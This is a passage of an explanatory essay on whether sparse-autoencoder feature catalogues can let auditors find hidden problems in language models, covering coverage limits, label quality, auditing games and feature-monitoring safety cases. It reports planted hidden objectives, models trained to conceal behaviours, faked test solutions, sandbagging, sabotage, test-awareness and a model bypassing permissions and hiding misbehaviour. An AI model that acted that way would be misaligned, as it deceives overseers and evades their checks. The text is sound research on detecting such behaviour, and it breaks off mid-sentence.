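Gao and colleagues did study how the error falls as catalogues grow. For GPT-4, they fitted a formula for the share of variance that a catalogue fails to rebuild, where n is the number of entries and k the number active per token:

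share missed = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k · ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

The first term shrinks as n grows. The second doesn't depend on n at all, so a longer catalogue does nothing to reduce it. With 128 entries active per token, the formula gives these values:

| Entries | Variance missed |
|---|---|
| 131,072 | 34% |
| 16.8 million | 23% |
| 1 billion | 20% |
| No limit | 18% |

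The last two rows are rough because they extrapolate far beyond the catalogues that OpenAI trained. But if the formula is anywhere near right, a catalogue 60 times longer than the one for GPT-4 would miss almost as much as that one does.

Gao and colleagues hadn't expected a floor like this. They suggest that activations may contain other kinds of structure, or unstructured noise that no dictionary can compress. An auditor can probably ignore the floor if it is noise, but it could be the part she most needs to see if it consists of quantities that are active on every token, such as the estimate of a reader's scrutiny.

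These averages show that the catalogues of 2023 and 2024 left out a good deal that matters for predicting ordinary text. They cannot settle whether everything a catalogue leaves out is harmless, because a missing feature for a secret password would barely change them.

### Olah's "dark matter"

In a short note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (July 2024), Olah tried to estimate how many features were missing. Anthropic asks readers to treat the series like remarks at a lab meeting.

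Olah started from a catalogue of 13 million features, which included some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods. Claude could also answer questions about small coffee shops in the city and about which streets cross. Olah presumed that each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such shops, streets and parks. If each of these has a feature too, there must be at least a hundred times as many features as in the catalogue, "and probably more". That would be at least 1.3 billion features in one layer.

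The same argument applies to people, including Olah. He also raised the possibility of "memorization features", which would be active only on particular passages the model has memorized. There could be an extremely large number of these, each active on almost no text.

Olah therefore compared rare features to dark matter, in the older sense of matter that astronomers can't observe directly but can detect by its influence. Autoencoders would be like a telescope that shows the brightest stars first and fainter ones as it improves. On this view, rare features might be the vast majority, and those below some frequency might be effectively impossible to find without a breakthrough. He noted that rare features are also less important because they are uncommon. That holds for understanding what a model usually does, but not for finding the rare input that makes it dangerous.

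The estimate depends on the assumption that each shop has its own feature. Templeton and colleagues' point about New York City also applies here, because a model could represent a coffee shop by combining features for coffee, the neighbourhood and parts of the shop's name. Later layers might then store the details about the shop in their weights and retrieve them when needed. In that case Olah's estimate is too high, and the features it counts as missing are combinations of features already in the catalogue. An auditor would still have to examine those combinations, so her task would be no easier.

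A catalogue of 1.3 billion entries would be hard to use even if it existed, since reading it at one entry per second would take 41 years. Training an autoencoder that large would also take a great deal of computing, which grows with the number of entries multiplied by the number of training tokens. In Gao and colleagues' experiments with GPT-4, the number of tokens needed grew roughly as the number of entries to the power 0.65. At that rate, a catalogue a hundred times longer would need about 20 times as many tokens and 2,000 times as much computing. They add that this growth can't stay so slow indefinitely, because there would eventually be too few examples to learn each entry. Templeton and colleagues assume that the tokens needed grow in proportion to the entries, so a hundredfold increase in entries would need 10,000 times as much computing.

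Templeton and colleagues thought it quite likely that they were "orders of magnitude short" of all the features in the one layer they studied. They expected that finding every feature in every layer would take much more computing than Anthropic had used to train the model. They called this untenable and said the field needed far more efficient methods, perhaps autoencoders that run only a few blocks of dictionary entries for each token. Olah also considered finding such methods the critical open question.

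These figures date from 2024, and developers have since replaced both Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4. A catalogue made in 2026 could well do better, but coverage of the two large models was so far from complete that ordinary progress wouldn't close the gap. Larger models also make the task harder. Gao and colleagues found that, with the same number of active entries, a larger language model needs a longer catalogue to reach the same accuracy, and that the error falls more slowly as the catalogue grows.

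### How well the labels fit

An auditor also needs the catalogue's entries to be labelled correctly. Early results were encouraging. In the one-layer model, a member of Bricken and colleagues' team scored how interpretable features and neurons were, without knowing which was which. He looked at examples across the whole range of activation strengths, because a neuron with several meanings can seem to have only one if he looks at just the strongest examples. The median neuron scored 0, meaning he couldn't even guess what it represented. The median feature scored 12, and any score above 8 counted as quite interpretable.

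Most tests of this kind measure *specificity*, which is how reliably the concept in a feature's label is present when the feature is active. An auditor who wants to infer something from an inactive feature needs to know its *sensitivity*, which is how reliably the feature is active when the concept is present. Templeton and colleagues found sensitivity harder to measure, because they would need an unbiased collection of texts about the concept.

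In the same *Circuits Updates*, researchers at Anthropic tried to build such a collection by having Claude 3.5 Sonnet read 160,000 text snippets and rate from 0 to 10 how relevant each was to four concepts, including the Golden Gate Bridge, brain science and transport infrastructure. They then checked how often the corresponding feature was active on the relevant snippets. The sample contained too few texts about the bridge to test that feature. For the others, they concluded that the labels were too loose. They found some evidence that several features together cover a broad topic, but they weren't sure that this explained every gap.

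The apostrophe problem also occurs in this commercial model. A feature labelled "brain sciences" may be active only on certain kinds of text about brains, and other features may cover the rest. If deception is divided among features in the same way, an auditor who monitors one deception feature will miss the kinds of deception that neighbouring features cover.

Gao and colleagues found that common scoring methods reward labels that are too broad. The label "stop" scored well for a feature that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", because the score mostly measured whether the label covered the cases where the feature was active. They expect this problem to get worse as catalogues grow and features become more specific. They also looked at random examples for GPT-4 features instead of the strongest ones, and say that many of the features did not yet have a single clear meaning.

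The most thorough test would be to replace the model's real activations with ones predicted from the labels alone. If the model still worked, the labels would have captured what matters. Bricken and colleagues considered this test but found it too expensive. They estimated that predicting 100,000 features from their labels over one 4,096-token text would cost $12,500 to $25,000 at 2023 prices. For 34 million features, the same calculation gives $4 million to $8 million per text. Gao and colleagues ran a much cheaper version on GPT-2 small, using simple rules about which tokens precede an activation instead of English labels. The rules explained more of the model than a weak baseline that used only pairs of neighbouring tokens.

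### Whether there is one list to complete

The coverage figures rest on the assumption that a definite list of features exists and that catalogues approach it as they grow. Bricken and colleagues conjectured something like this. They noticed that features split when they enlarged a dictionary. Their 512-entry dictionary had one feature for base64, a way of encoding data as letters and digits, and their 4,096-entry dictionary had three. One was mostly active on letters and another on digits. The third puzzled the researchers until they found that it responds to base64 that encodes ordinary text. Templeton and colleagues saw the same splitting in Claude 3 Sonnet, where one "San Francisco" feature in the smallest catalogue became two in the next and eleven in the largest.

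In Bricken and colleagues' account, a dictionary of unlimited size would return an idealised set of "true features", and a smaller dictionary summarises that set by merging similar features. If this is right, an auditor could start with a short catalogue and look more closely wherever something seemed suspicious. But their own results did not fit this account neatly, because features sometimes merged as well as split when the dictionary grew.

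Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) ran the first systematic test of the conjecture in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of features "canonical" if it is unique, complete and atomic (no feature in it breaks down into smaller ones). Enumerative safety arguably needs all three. The team trained eight dictionaries, with 768 to 98,304 entries, on one layer of GPT-2 small, and used two more for Google's Gemma 2 2B.

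Researchers tested for completeness by adding entries from a larger dictionary to a smaller one, one at a time. If an entry lowered the reconstruction error, the smaller dictionary had been missing information. If it raised the error, the smaller dictionary already had that information and now counted it twice. Comparing the entries' directions was a quick way to predict the result. For GPT-2, an entry was probably new if its cosine similarity to every entry in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7.

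By that rule, 657 of the 1,536 entries in the second-smallest dictionary were new. One was active on the phrase "make sure", and its closest matches in the smallest dictionary had a similarity of only about 0.3. The smallest dictionary also rebuilt activations noticeably worse on texts where this entry was active. Leask and colleagues found new entries at every increase in size they examined, up to 12,288 entries. Reconstruction error kept falling up to 98,304 entries, though the last doubling lowered it by only 6%. The smaller dictionaries had therefore missed some features completely, rather than just merging them.

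The other entries in larger dictionaries were versions of entries already in the smaller ones. Some came from splitting, but others resembled several of the smaller dictionaries' entries at once. The sparsity penalty can produce these combined entries. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes, so the natural list has six features. A blue square activates two of them, each at strength 1, for a penalty of 2λ. A dictionary with enough room can instead store a single entry for "blue square". If the two directions are perpendicular, their sum has length √2, so this entry activates at strength √2 and the penalty is only 1.41λ. Training therefore favours nine entries for the combinations over the six features that the network uses.

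The natural list for ten independent properties with three values each has 30 entries, one for each value, but the list of their combinations has 59,049. A growing catalogue could be filling up with such combinations, in which case its growth would be little evidence that it is getting closer to complete.

Leask and colleagues checked whether this happens in GPT-2 by training a second autoencoder to break down the directions in a dictionary of 49,152 entries into a smaller set of parts. The entry for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. To test such results, they gave a language model the descriptions of an entry's parts and asked it to pick the right entry out of five. It succeeded 73% of the time, against 20% for guessing. The parts also closely resembled the entries of an ordinary dictionary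 with about as many entries. However, they accounted for only 55% of the variance in the directions.

Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a unique and complete set of atomic features, and that researchers should choose a size to suit the task. They leave open whether such a set exists and claim only that sparse autoencoders don't find it. They studied two small models and no dictionaries on the scale of Anthropic's.

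Combined entries could even help an auditor. A large dictionary for the chemical plant's model might well contain a single entry for "an inspector is about to see a bad figure", which she would be much more likely to notice than the separate features. But she can't count on it, because the autoencoder learns combinations that are common in its training text, whether or not they are dangerous. A larger dictionary could also split a general deception feature into hundreds of narrow ones, for false insurance claims or bluffing at cards, say, making the one that matters hard to find.

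### Different runs, different lists

The most direct evidence against a single list of features comes from training the same autoencoder twice. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, did this with Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, changing only the random starting weights. With dictionaries of about 131,000 entries, the runs shared only 30% of their features. Runs also learned different features across several layers of three language models, on two data sets and with several kinds of autoencoder.

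One explanation is that the model has a definite list of features and each run finds only part of it. The length of that list could then be estimated the way ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. If each run drew 131,000 features at random from a fixed list, a 30% overlap would imply a list of about 437,000 features. Real runs find common features more easily than rare ones, which inflates the overlap, so the true list would be longer. An auditor could then make progress by training many autoencoders and combining their catalogues.

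The other explanation is that the activations don't determine the features, and each run settles on one of many equally good descriptions. In that case, combining catalogues would only produce a longer list of alternatives. Paulo and Belrose lean this way, and think researchers should treat a catalogue as a useful way to break up the activations rather than an exhaustive list of the features a model "truly" uses.

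Bricken and colleagues had obtained a more reassuring result from a harder test. They compared features from two separately trained transformers and found that the typical feature in one had a counterpart in the other whose activity correlated with its own at 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. But they used dictionaries of 4,096 entries and reported how good the typical match was, while Paulo and Belrose counted the features that two much larger dictionaries share. The stable features that Peng and colleagues found in embedding models also came from small dictionaries. All three findings would make sense if the most common features are stable and the rarer ones that larger dictionaries add are not. However, these experiments weren't designed to test that idea, and they differ in too many ways to establish it.

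Paulo and Belrose also found that TopK autoencoders depended more on the random start than the older kind, which penalises activation strength, even when both had the same number of active entries. Gao and colleagues had chosen TopK for GPT-4 because it rebuilds activations more accurately, but they point out that accuracy alone can't be the goal. An infinitely long dictionary could have an entry for every possible direction. One active entry would then rebuild any activation perfectly, and the catalogue would contain no information about the model.

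Two runs can also have no features in common and still capture the same plane. If a model stores the time of day on a circle, one run might describe the circle with three arrows at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another with arrows at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Each arrow is at least 60 degrees from every arrow in the other run, so their cosine similarity is never above 0.5 and a comparison like Leask and colleagues' would find no matches. Yet either set can rebuild any point on the plane. A list of planes might therefore be stable across runs even when a list of arrows isn't. The auditor would have to work out what each plane represents, and a label for any one arrow, such as "early morning", would describe only a small part of it.

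## Audits that search a feature catalogue for hidden problems

A catalogue with large gaps can still help an auditor find a hidden problem, because one relevant feature may be enough to lead her to it. In some experiments, researchers planted the problem or could measure the behaviour directly, so they could count how often a search succeeded. Developers also search the features of new models before release, when nobody knows what problems there are to find.

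### One hidden objective and four teams

In an *auditing game*, one team plants a hidden objective in a model and other teams try to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known game in 2025. Reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, often have biases that the language model can exploit. The researchers trained a model on invented documents describing such biases, then trained it to exploit some of them. The model also exploited others that its training had never rewarded, which suggested that it had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models. The researchers also trained it not to reveal this aim.

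Four teams investigated the model without knowing any of this. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. They used sparse autoencoders, behavioural tests and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only chat with the model and did not find the objective.

If a catalogued feature for biased reward models is active while the model writes a recipe, an auditor can read the texts that activate it most and may find the invented documents. But she could also find the documents by searching the training data for passages on suspicious themes. The researchers tried such a search after the game, and it worked well without a catalogue. The game's result is therefore good evidence that auditors with full access can find a planted objective, but weaker evidence that they need a list of features to do so.

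People can play the game only once, since afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025) describes an AI agent that played it many times with tools for conversation, data analysis and interpretability. In one successful run, output from the interpretability tool suggested that the model recommended bottled water too often, and the agent confirmed this by talking to the model. A single agent won 13% of the time, often failing because it fixated on an early guess. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%.

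One study found that interpretability tools and searching the training data by meaning were both key to an agent winning an auditing game. The agent was developed on this same game, so it may do worse on others.

### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

A test on one model can't show which tools work in general. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted one of 14 behaviours in each of many copies of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. One copy quietly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, for example, and another flatters every user. They trained each copy on either 40,000 invented documents that describe its behaviour or 3,000 conversations that demonstrate it. They then used one of two methods to train each copy not to admit the behaviour, which gave 56 models.

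The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the target, and in most conditions it had one additional tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any was right. The researchers ran the agent 16 times for every combination of target model and tool.

For the catalogue tool, the audited model was run on 50 general questions, and the 50 most active features at each token were listed. Tokens whose features had no common theme were discarded as probable noise. The most successful tools didn't look inside the model. One has the model continue raw text instead of answering in a chat, and another writes the first words of the model's answer. In the versions that worked best, a second language model wrote many varied prompts for these tools.

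| What the agent had besides chat | Success on all 56 models | Success on one model that argues against AI regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% | 1 of 16 runs |
| Sparse autoencoder features | Little better than nothing | 8 of 16 |
| Text continuation, many prompts | 58.0% | 15 of 16 |
| Starting the target's answer, many prompts | 51.6% | 15 of 16 |

The last column shows the case most favourable to the catalogue among those Sheshadri and colleagues describe. Features for AI governance and criticism of government led the agent to ask about AI policy, and it found the bias there. The prompting tools still did better, as did an "activation oracle" (a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations), which succeeded in 14 of 16 runs.

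The five tools that read or alter activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, which were trained on documents with the weaker of the two secrecy methods. On models with the stronger secrecy training, the tools lowered the success rate by three or four points.

One failure is relevant to the premise that an auditor would recognise danger in a list of features. A model had learned to fake solutions to impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. The catalogue tool found a feature for "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", which was close to the hidden behaviour, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the behaviour. A more capable agent might have made the connection, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect agents to make better use of tools' output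 as they improve.

Another model gave only positive feedback to people who said they were researchers at Anthropic. None of the tools that use activations helped the agent find this, probably because few or none of the 50 general questions came from such a person, so the relevant features would not have been active.

This example also shows how far these experiments are from enumerative safety. The agents looked only at the features that were active on a sample of inputs, not at the whole catalogue. An auditor who read every entry would not depend on the sample, but she would have to pick out the relevant entry from its label alone.

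### Secrets, and why planted ones may be easy to find

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, compared similar tools on models that kept smaller secrets. One model gave hints about a secret word without saying it. Another followed encoded instructions but refused to decode them for the user, and a third behaved as though it knew the user's gender but denied knowing it.

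Hundreds of features may be active at once, so the researchers ranked them:

score(f) = (average strength of f on the chosen tokens) × ln(1/d)

Here d is the share of all tokens on which the feature is active. A feature with an average strength of 2 that is active on one token in 1,000 scores 13.8. One with a strength of 5 that is active on half of all tokens scores only 3.5. The formula therefore favours features that are unusual for the model.

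The researchers gave descriptions of the top features to a small language model that had to guess the secret. In ordinary conversations, the descriptions raised its success rate in most settings. The same information from the original model, before the secret was added, gave almost no benefit, so the features reflected something the training had added. However, writing the start of the model's answer for it worked better in most settings, and revealed the encoded instructions and the user's gender more than 90% of the time.

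The catalogue did less well when Cywiński and colleagues asked for the secret directly. They explain that a model can refuse without using the secret, so the secret may not appear in its activations at all. If the chemical plant's model declines to discuss its reports, its features for inspectors and good figures may stay inactive throughout the interview.

In an earlier draft, they also overestimated how well tools that read activations could find the secret word. They had trained two of the models only on data related to the secret, which biased the activations strongly towards it. They corrected this by adding ten times as much unrelated chat data. Sheshadri and colleagues raise the same concern about their own models, because training on a narrow subject changes a small and readable part of a network. A problem that develops gradually over the whole of training might be harder to find.

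Auditors also need to know how often a tool would lead them to accuse a harmless model, and most of these games don't measure this. In *AuditBench*, for example, every model has a planted behaviour, and the agent loses no points for its nine wrong guesses.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) mixed harmless models with ones that deliberately did badly on tests, and asked one team to tell them apart. The team used no sparse autoencoders before it learned which models were which. The autoencoders looked promising afterwards, but the paper warns that this is not strong evidence that they would have worked during the game. Ten models and one team were too few to estimate any method's detection rate.

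### Comparisons with a linear probe

If an auditor already knows what she is looking for, she can train a *linear probe* instead of building a catalogue. She collects examples with and without some property, records the activation x for each, and fits a list of weights w and a number b so that

score(x) = w · x + b

is high when the property is present and low when it is absent. The probe can use any direction in the activation. A probe built on a catalogue is limited to a few of the catalogue's entries:

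score(x) = v₁f₁(x) + … + vₖfₖ(x) + b

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared catalogue features with a probe at detecting whether a user's request to a Gemma model has a harmful purpose. They expected the features to do better on unfamiliar data, because a probe with thousands of weights can fit accidental patterns in its training examples, whereas a few meaningful features should capture what makes a request harmful. They tested this with requests from new sources, including harmful requests that look harmless and harmless ones that look harmful, such as a request to put a harmful text into capital letters.

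Each probe's score is the chance that it rates a random harmful request above a random harmless one. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on unfamiliar data. A probe using the best single feature couldn't fit even the training examples. A probe using about 20 features fitted them and did well on new examples from the same sources, but was clearly worse on unfamiliar data. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

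A second experiment concerns the fifth premise, that what the list leaves out doesn't matter. Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstructions of the activations, which lack only the reconstruction error. The probe's score dropped by about 0.002 on familiar data and by 0.048 on unfamiliar data, where it put about one pair in 20 in the wrong order instead of one in 1,000. The catalogue had left out information about harmful intent, and testing on familiar data barely revealed the loss.

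The researchers offer several explanations and suspect a mixture of them. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, even in a perfect catalogue. The catalogue may lack the right features, or its features may be poorly learned. Or it may represent accidental patterns just as well as meaningful ones, in which case using few features offers no protection against the accidental ones. If the first explanation is the main one, a longer catalogue wouldn't help, and an auditor would find no entry for harmful intent.

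### Disagreement over the probe results

Other comparisons mostly agree with this result. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), by Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues, covers a much wider range of data sets. Probes on sparse autoencoder features did better on some of them, but the researchers found no way of combining these with ordinary probes that consistently beat a combination of ordinary methods alone. Smith and colleagues report that Apollo Research also found linear probes better at detecting deceptive behaviour.

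In 2024, however, Bricken and colleagues found that features sometimes had an advantage in recognising text about biological weapons when the probe could use all the tokens of a prompt instead of just one. Gallifant and colleagues reported in 2025 that probes using a whole catalogue of features beat ordinary ones, but the catalogue probes used information from many tokens, while the ordinary probes read only the last token.

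Lamsiyah and colleagues examined why these papers disagree. Kantamneni and colleagues had also tried an ordinary probe that learns which tokens to attend to, and the features' apparent advantage shrank against this stronger baseline. Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that the choice of baseline doesn't explain every difference, since the studies also used different features, classifiers and ways of summarising a text. Any advantage of the catalogue for detecting known concepts seems to be small and to depend on the comparison.

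The comparison with probes may also be the wrong test of a catalogue. *Position* (2025), a paper on using sparse autoencoders "to discover unknowns", argues that the negative results all come from tasks where researchers already know the concept. A probe can't look for something that nobody has named. This is the stronger defence, since catching unforeseen problems was part of the original case for a complete list.

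Smith and colleagues, for example, looked for the features that best separated harmful requests from harmless ones and found one for question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, while the harmful requests were all instructions. They doubt they would have noticed this with linear probes alone. Fixing the mistake helped the linear probes too, so the comparison slightly understates what the catalogue contributed.

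However, Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws in data sets by training an ordinary probe and reading the texts that gave it the highest scores. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* therefore concludes that simple methods do as well as the catalogue on this task too. The auditing games are probably a better test of whether a catalogue helps find unknown concepts, because the auditor doesn't know the answer in advance. In these games, catalogues have found hidden behaviours, but other tools have usually found more.

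### Behaviour that nobody planted

Planted problems may be unusually easy to read from activations, so researchers have also tried tools on behaviour that arises by itself. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for odd behaviour in a model's responses, then edits the prompt to find the cause. In one case, a Gemma model made a coding error that seemed to come from misleading parameter names. If that was the cause, renaming the parameters should remove the error. The system tries 5 to 15 such edits for each behaviour and compares how often it occurs across 30 responses.

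The researchers then showed an AI agent a transcript and one proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. Some agents could also take five readings of the model's activations using a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle or a natural-language autoencoder, which turns activations into written descriptions. All three tools had helped in earlier games with planted behaviours, but here agents with a tool did no better than an agent that only read the transcript.

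The result held for several target models and three families of predicting agents. *Would this change your answer?*, the full paper, reports that Claude Fable 5 spent a night trying to improve the prompts and settings for each tool, without success. The tools changed the agents' answers, but the useful and misleading readings cancelled out.

The reason may be that the tools describe what is present in an activation rather than what causes what. For edits that changed the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's output included the causal connection in only 0.6% of cases. It usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but the agent could already see both in the transcript. This matters for enumerative safety because a list of features, unlike a list of circuits, doesn't show what causes what.

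An example in Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes much of its interpretability research, shows how a label can mislead in the same way. Two features were active on the same token of a prompt, and both responded to the word "green" and to code about the colour. The model answered "Green". When researchers suppressed one feature, the answer became "Red", but suppressing the other changed nothing. An auditor could not have told from the labels which feature affected the answer.

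Interventions on features can fill this gap. Anthropic's November 2025 *Circuits Updates* examines why Claude 3.5 Haiku gives wrong answers to multiple-choice questions when the user seems to have a harmful purpose. On 129 two-choice questions, stating a harmful intent lowered the model's accuracy from 100% to 48.1%.

A feature for correct answers was still more active on the right option in 93% of cases, which suggests that the model represented the correct answer but did not give it. The researchers then found a feature that is active when the model detects harm and offers an alternative. When they suppressed this one feature, accuracy recovered to 93%.

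The researchers next searched for other features that interact with this feature in the same way, and found one for users listing medical symptoms. The model does tend to send such users to a doctor instead of answering. The connections in the catalogue therefore led the researchers from one kind of withholding to another. But the reconstruction error also interacts with the same feature in ways they could not fully describe, so they can't say how many other kinds of withholding there are.

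### Feature searches before a release

Anthropic has used its feature catalogues to examine models it was about to release. The system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025), the testing report published with the model, describes a comparison of features before and after the later stages of training. The researchers examined the features whose activity had grown most on a set of test conversations. Several responded to fake or suspicious content, which suggested that the model had become better at noticing artificial tests.

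When the researchers suppressed representations of this kind, the model misbehaved more often in some tests, so its good results may have depended partly on recognising the tests. Anthropic still considered the model better aligned than its predecessors. The finding was a reason to trust the behavioural tests somewhat less, and outsiders could not have learned this from the model's answers alone.

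Comparing a model's features before and after training narrows a catalogue of millions of entries to the few that changed most. But it could miss dangerous behaviour that combines existing features in a new way. The plant's model might already have had features for inspectors, bad readings and good figures before its later training, which added only the connections between them. If one in a thousand of the good figures it states is false, the average activity of the good-figure feature will barely change. The comparison also depends on the test conversations, which might not include an inspector.

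More recent system cards include claims about what a model believed when it misbehaved. Karvonen and colleagues quote claims that a model "viewed its permissions bypass as a legitimate strategy" and that it "knew its cleanup code was concealing misbehavior". Such claims could be valuable, and the tools may work better on sophisticated behaviour like this than on coding mistakes. But the first claim is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed the permissions had it thought this was forbidden, which is a causal claim.

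Researchers also often take these readings after the model has acted, and a representation of a past deception may be quite different from an intention to deceive. Templeton and colleagues made a similar point about features in Claude 3 Sonnet when they distinguished between knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying.

Most case studies in system cards also lack a comparison with someone who reads only the transcript, so Karvonen and colleagues generally can't tell how much the interpretability tools added. They recommend treating causal claims based on the tools as only suggestive until the tools do better on the team's test. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic, and their caution applies to the company's own practice.

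### When a search finds nothing

An auditor can check a finding without knowing how complete her catalogue is. If she notices that the plant's model has a feature for stating a good figure, she can give the model a bad reading and tell it that an inspector will see the report. If it writes 45 when the gauge shows 80, she has found the problem. False leads take up her time, but further tests will usually expose them.

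She has no such test to run when she finds nothing. What she can conclude depends on the chance s that the search would have found a problem if there was one. Let π be the probability of a problem before the search, and suppose for simplicity that the search never raises a false alarm. The probability that a problem remains after a search that finds nothing is then

π(1 − s) / (π(1 − s) + 1 − π)

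If π is 10%, the results are:

| Chance that the search would find the problem | Probability of a problem after finding nothing |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 20% | 8.2% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 100% | 0% |

Enumerative safety aims for the last row. Suppose instead that the catalogue contains the relevant feature 60% of the time, its label is good enough in 70% of those cases, and the auditor then recognises the danger 50% of the time. The search would find the problem 21% of the time, and finding nothing would lower the probability of a problem only from 10% to about 8%. With a complete catalogue but the same labels and auditor, the search would still find the problem only 35% of the time.

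Researchers can use auditing games to estimate s, at least for problems like those planted in the games. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, estimated it for Anthropic's behavioural audits, which don't depend on a feature catalogue. Anthropic had cited these audits as evidence that its current models were unlikely to sabotage its work. To test this evidence, the researchers trained three models to sabotage Anthropic and asked an auditor to pick them out from a group of five.

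An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations, and a human researcher then had two hours to reach a verdict. He classified all five models correctly. He put the probability of sabotage above 97% for each of the three saboteurs and below 50% for each of the two harmless models, though the harmless ones also raised some suspicion. The agent's own summary and scores identified only one saboteur, because averaging over thousands of conversations hid clear evidence in individual ones.

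Treutlein and colleagues limit their conclusion to overt sabotage, since they hadn't trained the models to hide it. If the audit finds nothing, Anthropic has a reason to think its model doesn't openly sabotage, but much less reason to rule out subtler problems. Developers could calibrate feature searches in the same way, by planting a range of problems and reporting both how many the search finds and the result for the real model. That would give s for the dangers they thought to plant, but a complete list was supposed to cover the dangers they hadn't thought of as well.

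## How proponents have qualified the claim since 2024

Auditors can measure how often a feature search finds the problems they plant, but nobody has such a figure for dangers that nobody thought to plant, so people in the field have to rely on judgement. Statements by the researchers who built the catalogues show what they came to expect and why, but can't settle whether a complete list is possible. A researcher who gives up a goal after years of work on it is probably a more reliable source than one who reports that it is within reach.

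### Disclaimers and hurdles in 2024

In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues reported that Claude 3 Sonnet had features for deception, power seeking and biological weapons, but wrote that the existence of these features should not by itself change anyone's view of how dangerous the model is. The model was trained on text about all these things, so it would be odd if it had no features for them. If almost every capable model has a deception feature, an auditor who can't find one should suspect a gap in her catalogue before she concludes that the model has none.

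Templeton and colleagues reissued the paper as a preprint in May 2026. The abstract still describes the set of features as incomplete, and the team still reports that it lacks rigorous methods for checking whether the features faithfully capture the model's computations. They may have left the old text unchanged, so this is weak evidence about what they think now.

Olah wrote in "The Next Five Hurdles", a note in the July 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, that a year earlier he would have named superposition as the most important open problem, perhaps followed by scale. He now thought that sparse autoencoders had brought very significant progress on superposition, and he listed the problems he expected to block researchers next.

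| Hurdle | What goes wrong | Consequence for an auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Missing features | Autoencoders don't find the rarest features | Her list is incomplete |
| Cross-layer superposition | Several layers each write part of one feature | A catalogue of one layer contains fragments |
| Attention superposition | Attention heads share jobs, and each head does several | She can't tell why the model moved information between tokens |
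| Interference weights | Overlapping features look connected when the model makes no use of the connection | Her list of connections contains false ones |
| Zooming out | Researchers understand many parts without understanding the whole | She may not recognise danger in the descriptions |

Missing features are the "dark matter" that Olah discussed elsewhere in the same issue. Cross-layer superposition can hide even a common feature. Suppose five layers each add 0.2 of a feature, so that it reaches full strength only after the fifth. The rule from the pentagon example, which subtracts 0.31 from every read-out, would give zero for each layer's contribution.

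The pentagon also shows where interference weights come from. If a neuron reads along the arrow for feature 1 with a weight of 1, the angles between the arrows also give it a connection of 0.31 to feature 2 and −0.81 to feature 3. If features 1 and 3 never occur together, the −0.81 may never matter, but it will still be on the auditor's list. A great many of the 900 trillion possible connections between two layers of 30 million features each could be of this kind.

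None of the five hurdles concerns whether the labels are right, although other researchers at Anthropic reported in the same issue that some labels were too loose. Olah was optimistic about the five because they were relatively unexplored and researchers could work on them in parallel, whereas superposition had held up everything that came after it. He wrote that researchers who cleared all five would still face the challenge of understanding the network.

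In another note, Olah loosened the definition of a feature. Elhage and colleagues had described each feature as one direction, which he now thought mixed up two claims. The first is that features are one-dimensional, and the second is that they behave linearly, meaning that they combine by addition and that a longer vector represents a stronger feature. He considers linearity much more fundamental, and thinks most interpretability work could adapt if some features had several dimensions.

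The change in what counts as a feature matters more for a complete list. If a model places the days of the week on a circle, with midnight on Tuesday between Tuesday and Wednesday, every point on the circle has its own direction. Counting each direction as a feature would make the list infinite, so an auditor would have to go through a list of circles and other shapes instead. Olah wasn't confident that any of these definitions of a feature would last.

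### A safety case that needs only some of the features

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Late in 2024, Anthropic published three sketches of safety cases for a future model that might be capable of sabotaging its developer's work. One of them relies on a feature catalogue. The sketches aren't company policy and all the evidence in them is imaginary, but they give a detailed picture of what a developer might try to certify without a complete list. The hypothetical developers take these steps:

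1. They train autoencoders on every layer. A weaker model, which shows no sign of being able to sabotage anything, labels the features.
2. They pick out the features related to sabotage. They sort these into features of moderate concern, such as deception, and features of high concern, such as an intention to carry out a harmful plan.
3. They watch the selected features while people use the model. A feature of high concern ends the session, and if this happens more than a handful of times, the developers go back to a weaker model.
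4. They check the method on three models that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave. Some of the watched features must be active whenever these models misbehave and inactive in harmless situations. Switching the features off must also stop the misbehaviour.

The argument doesn't require the features to be the model's real units of computation. It also doesn't require the list to be complete. Let W be the set of watched features and let A(f, u) mean that feature f is active on input u. Using the earlier notation, in which B(u) means that the model behaves badly on u, the developers need

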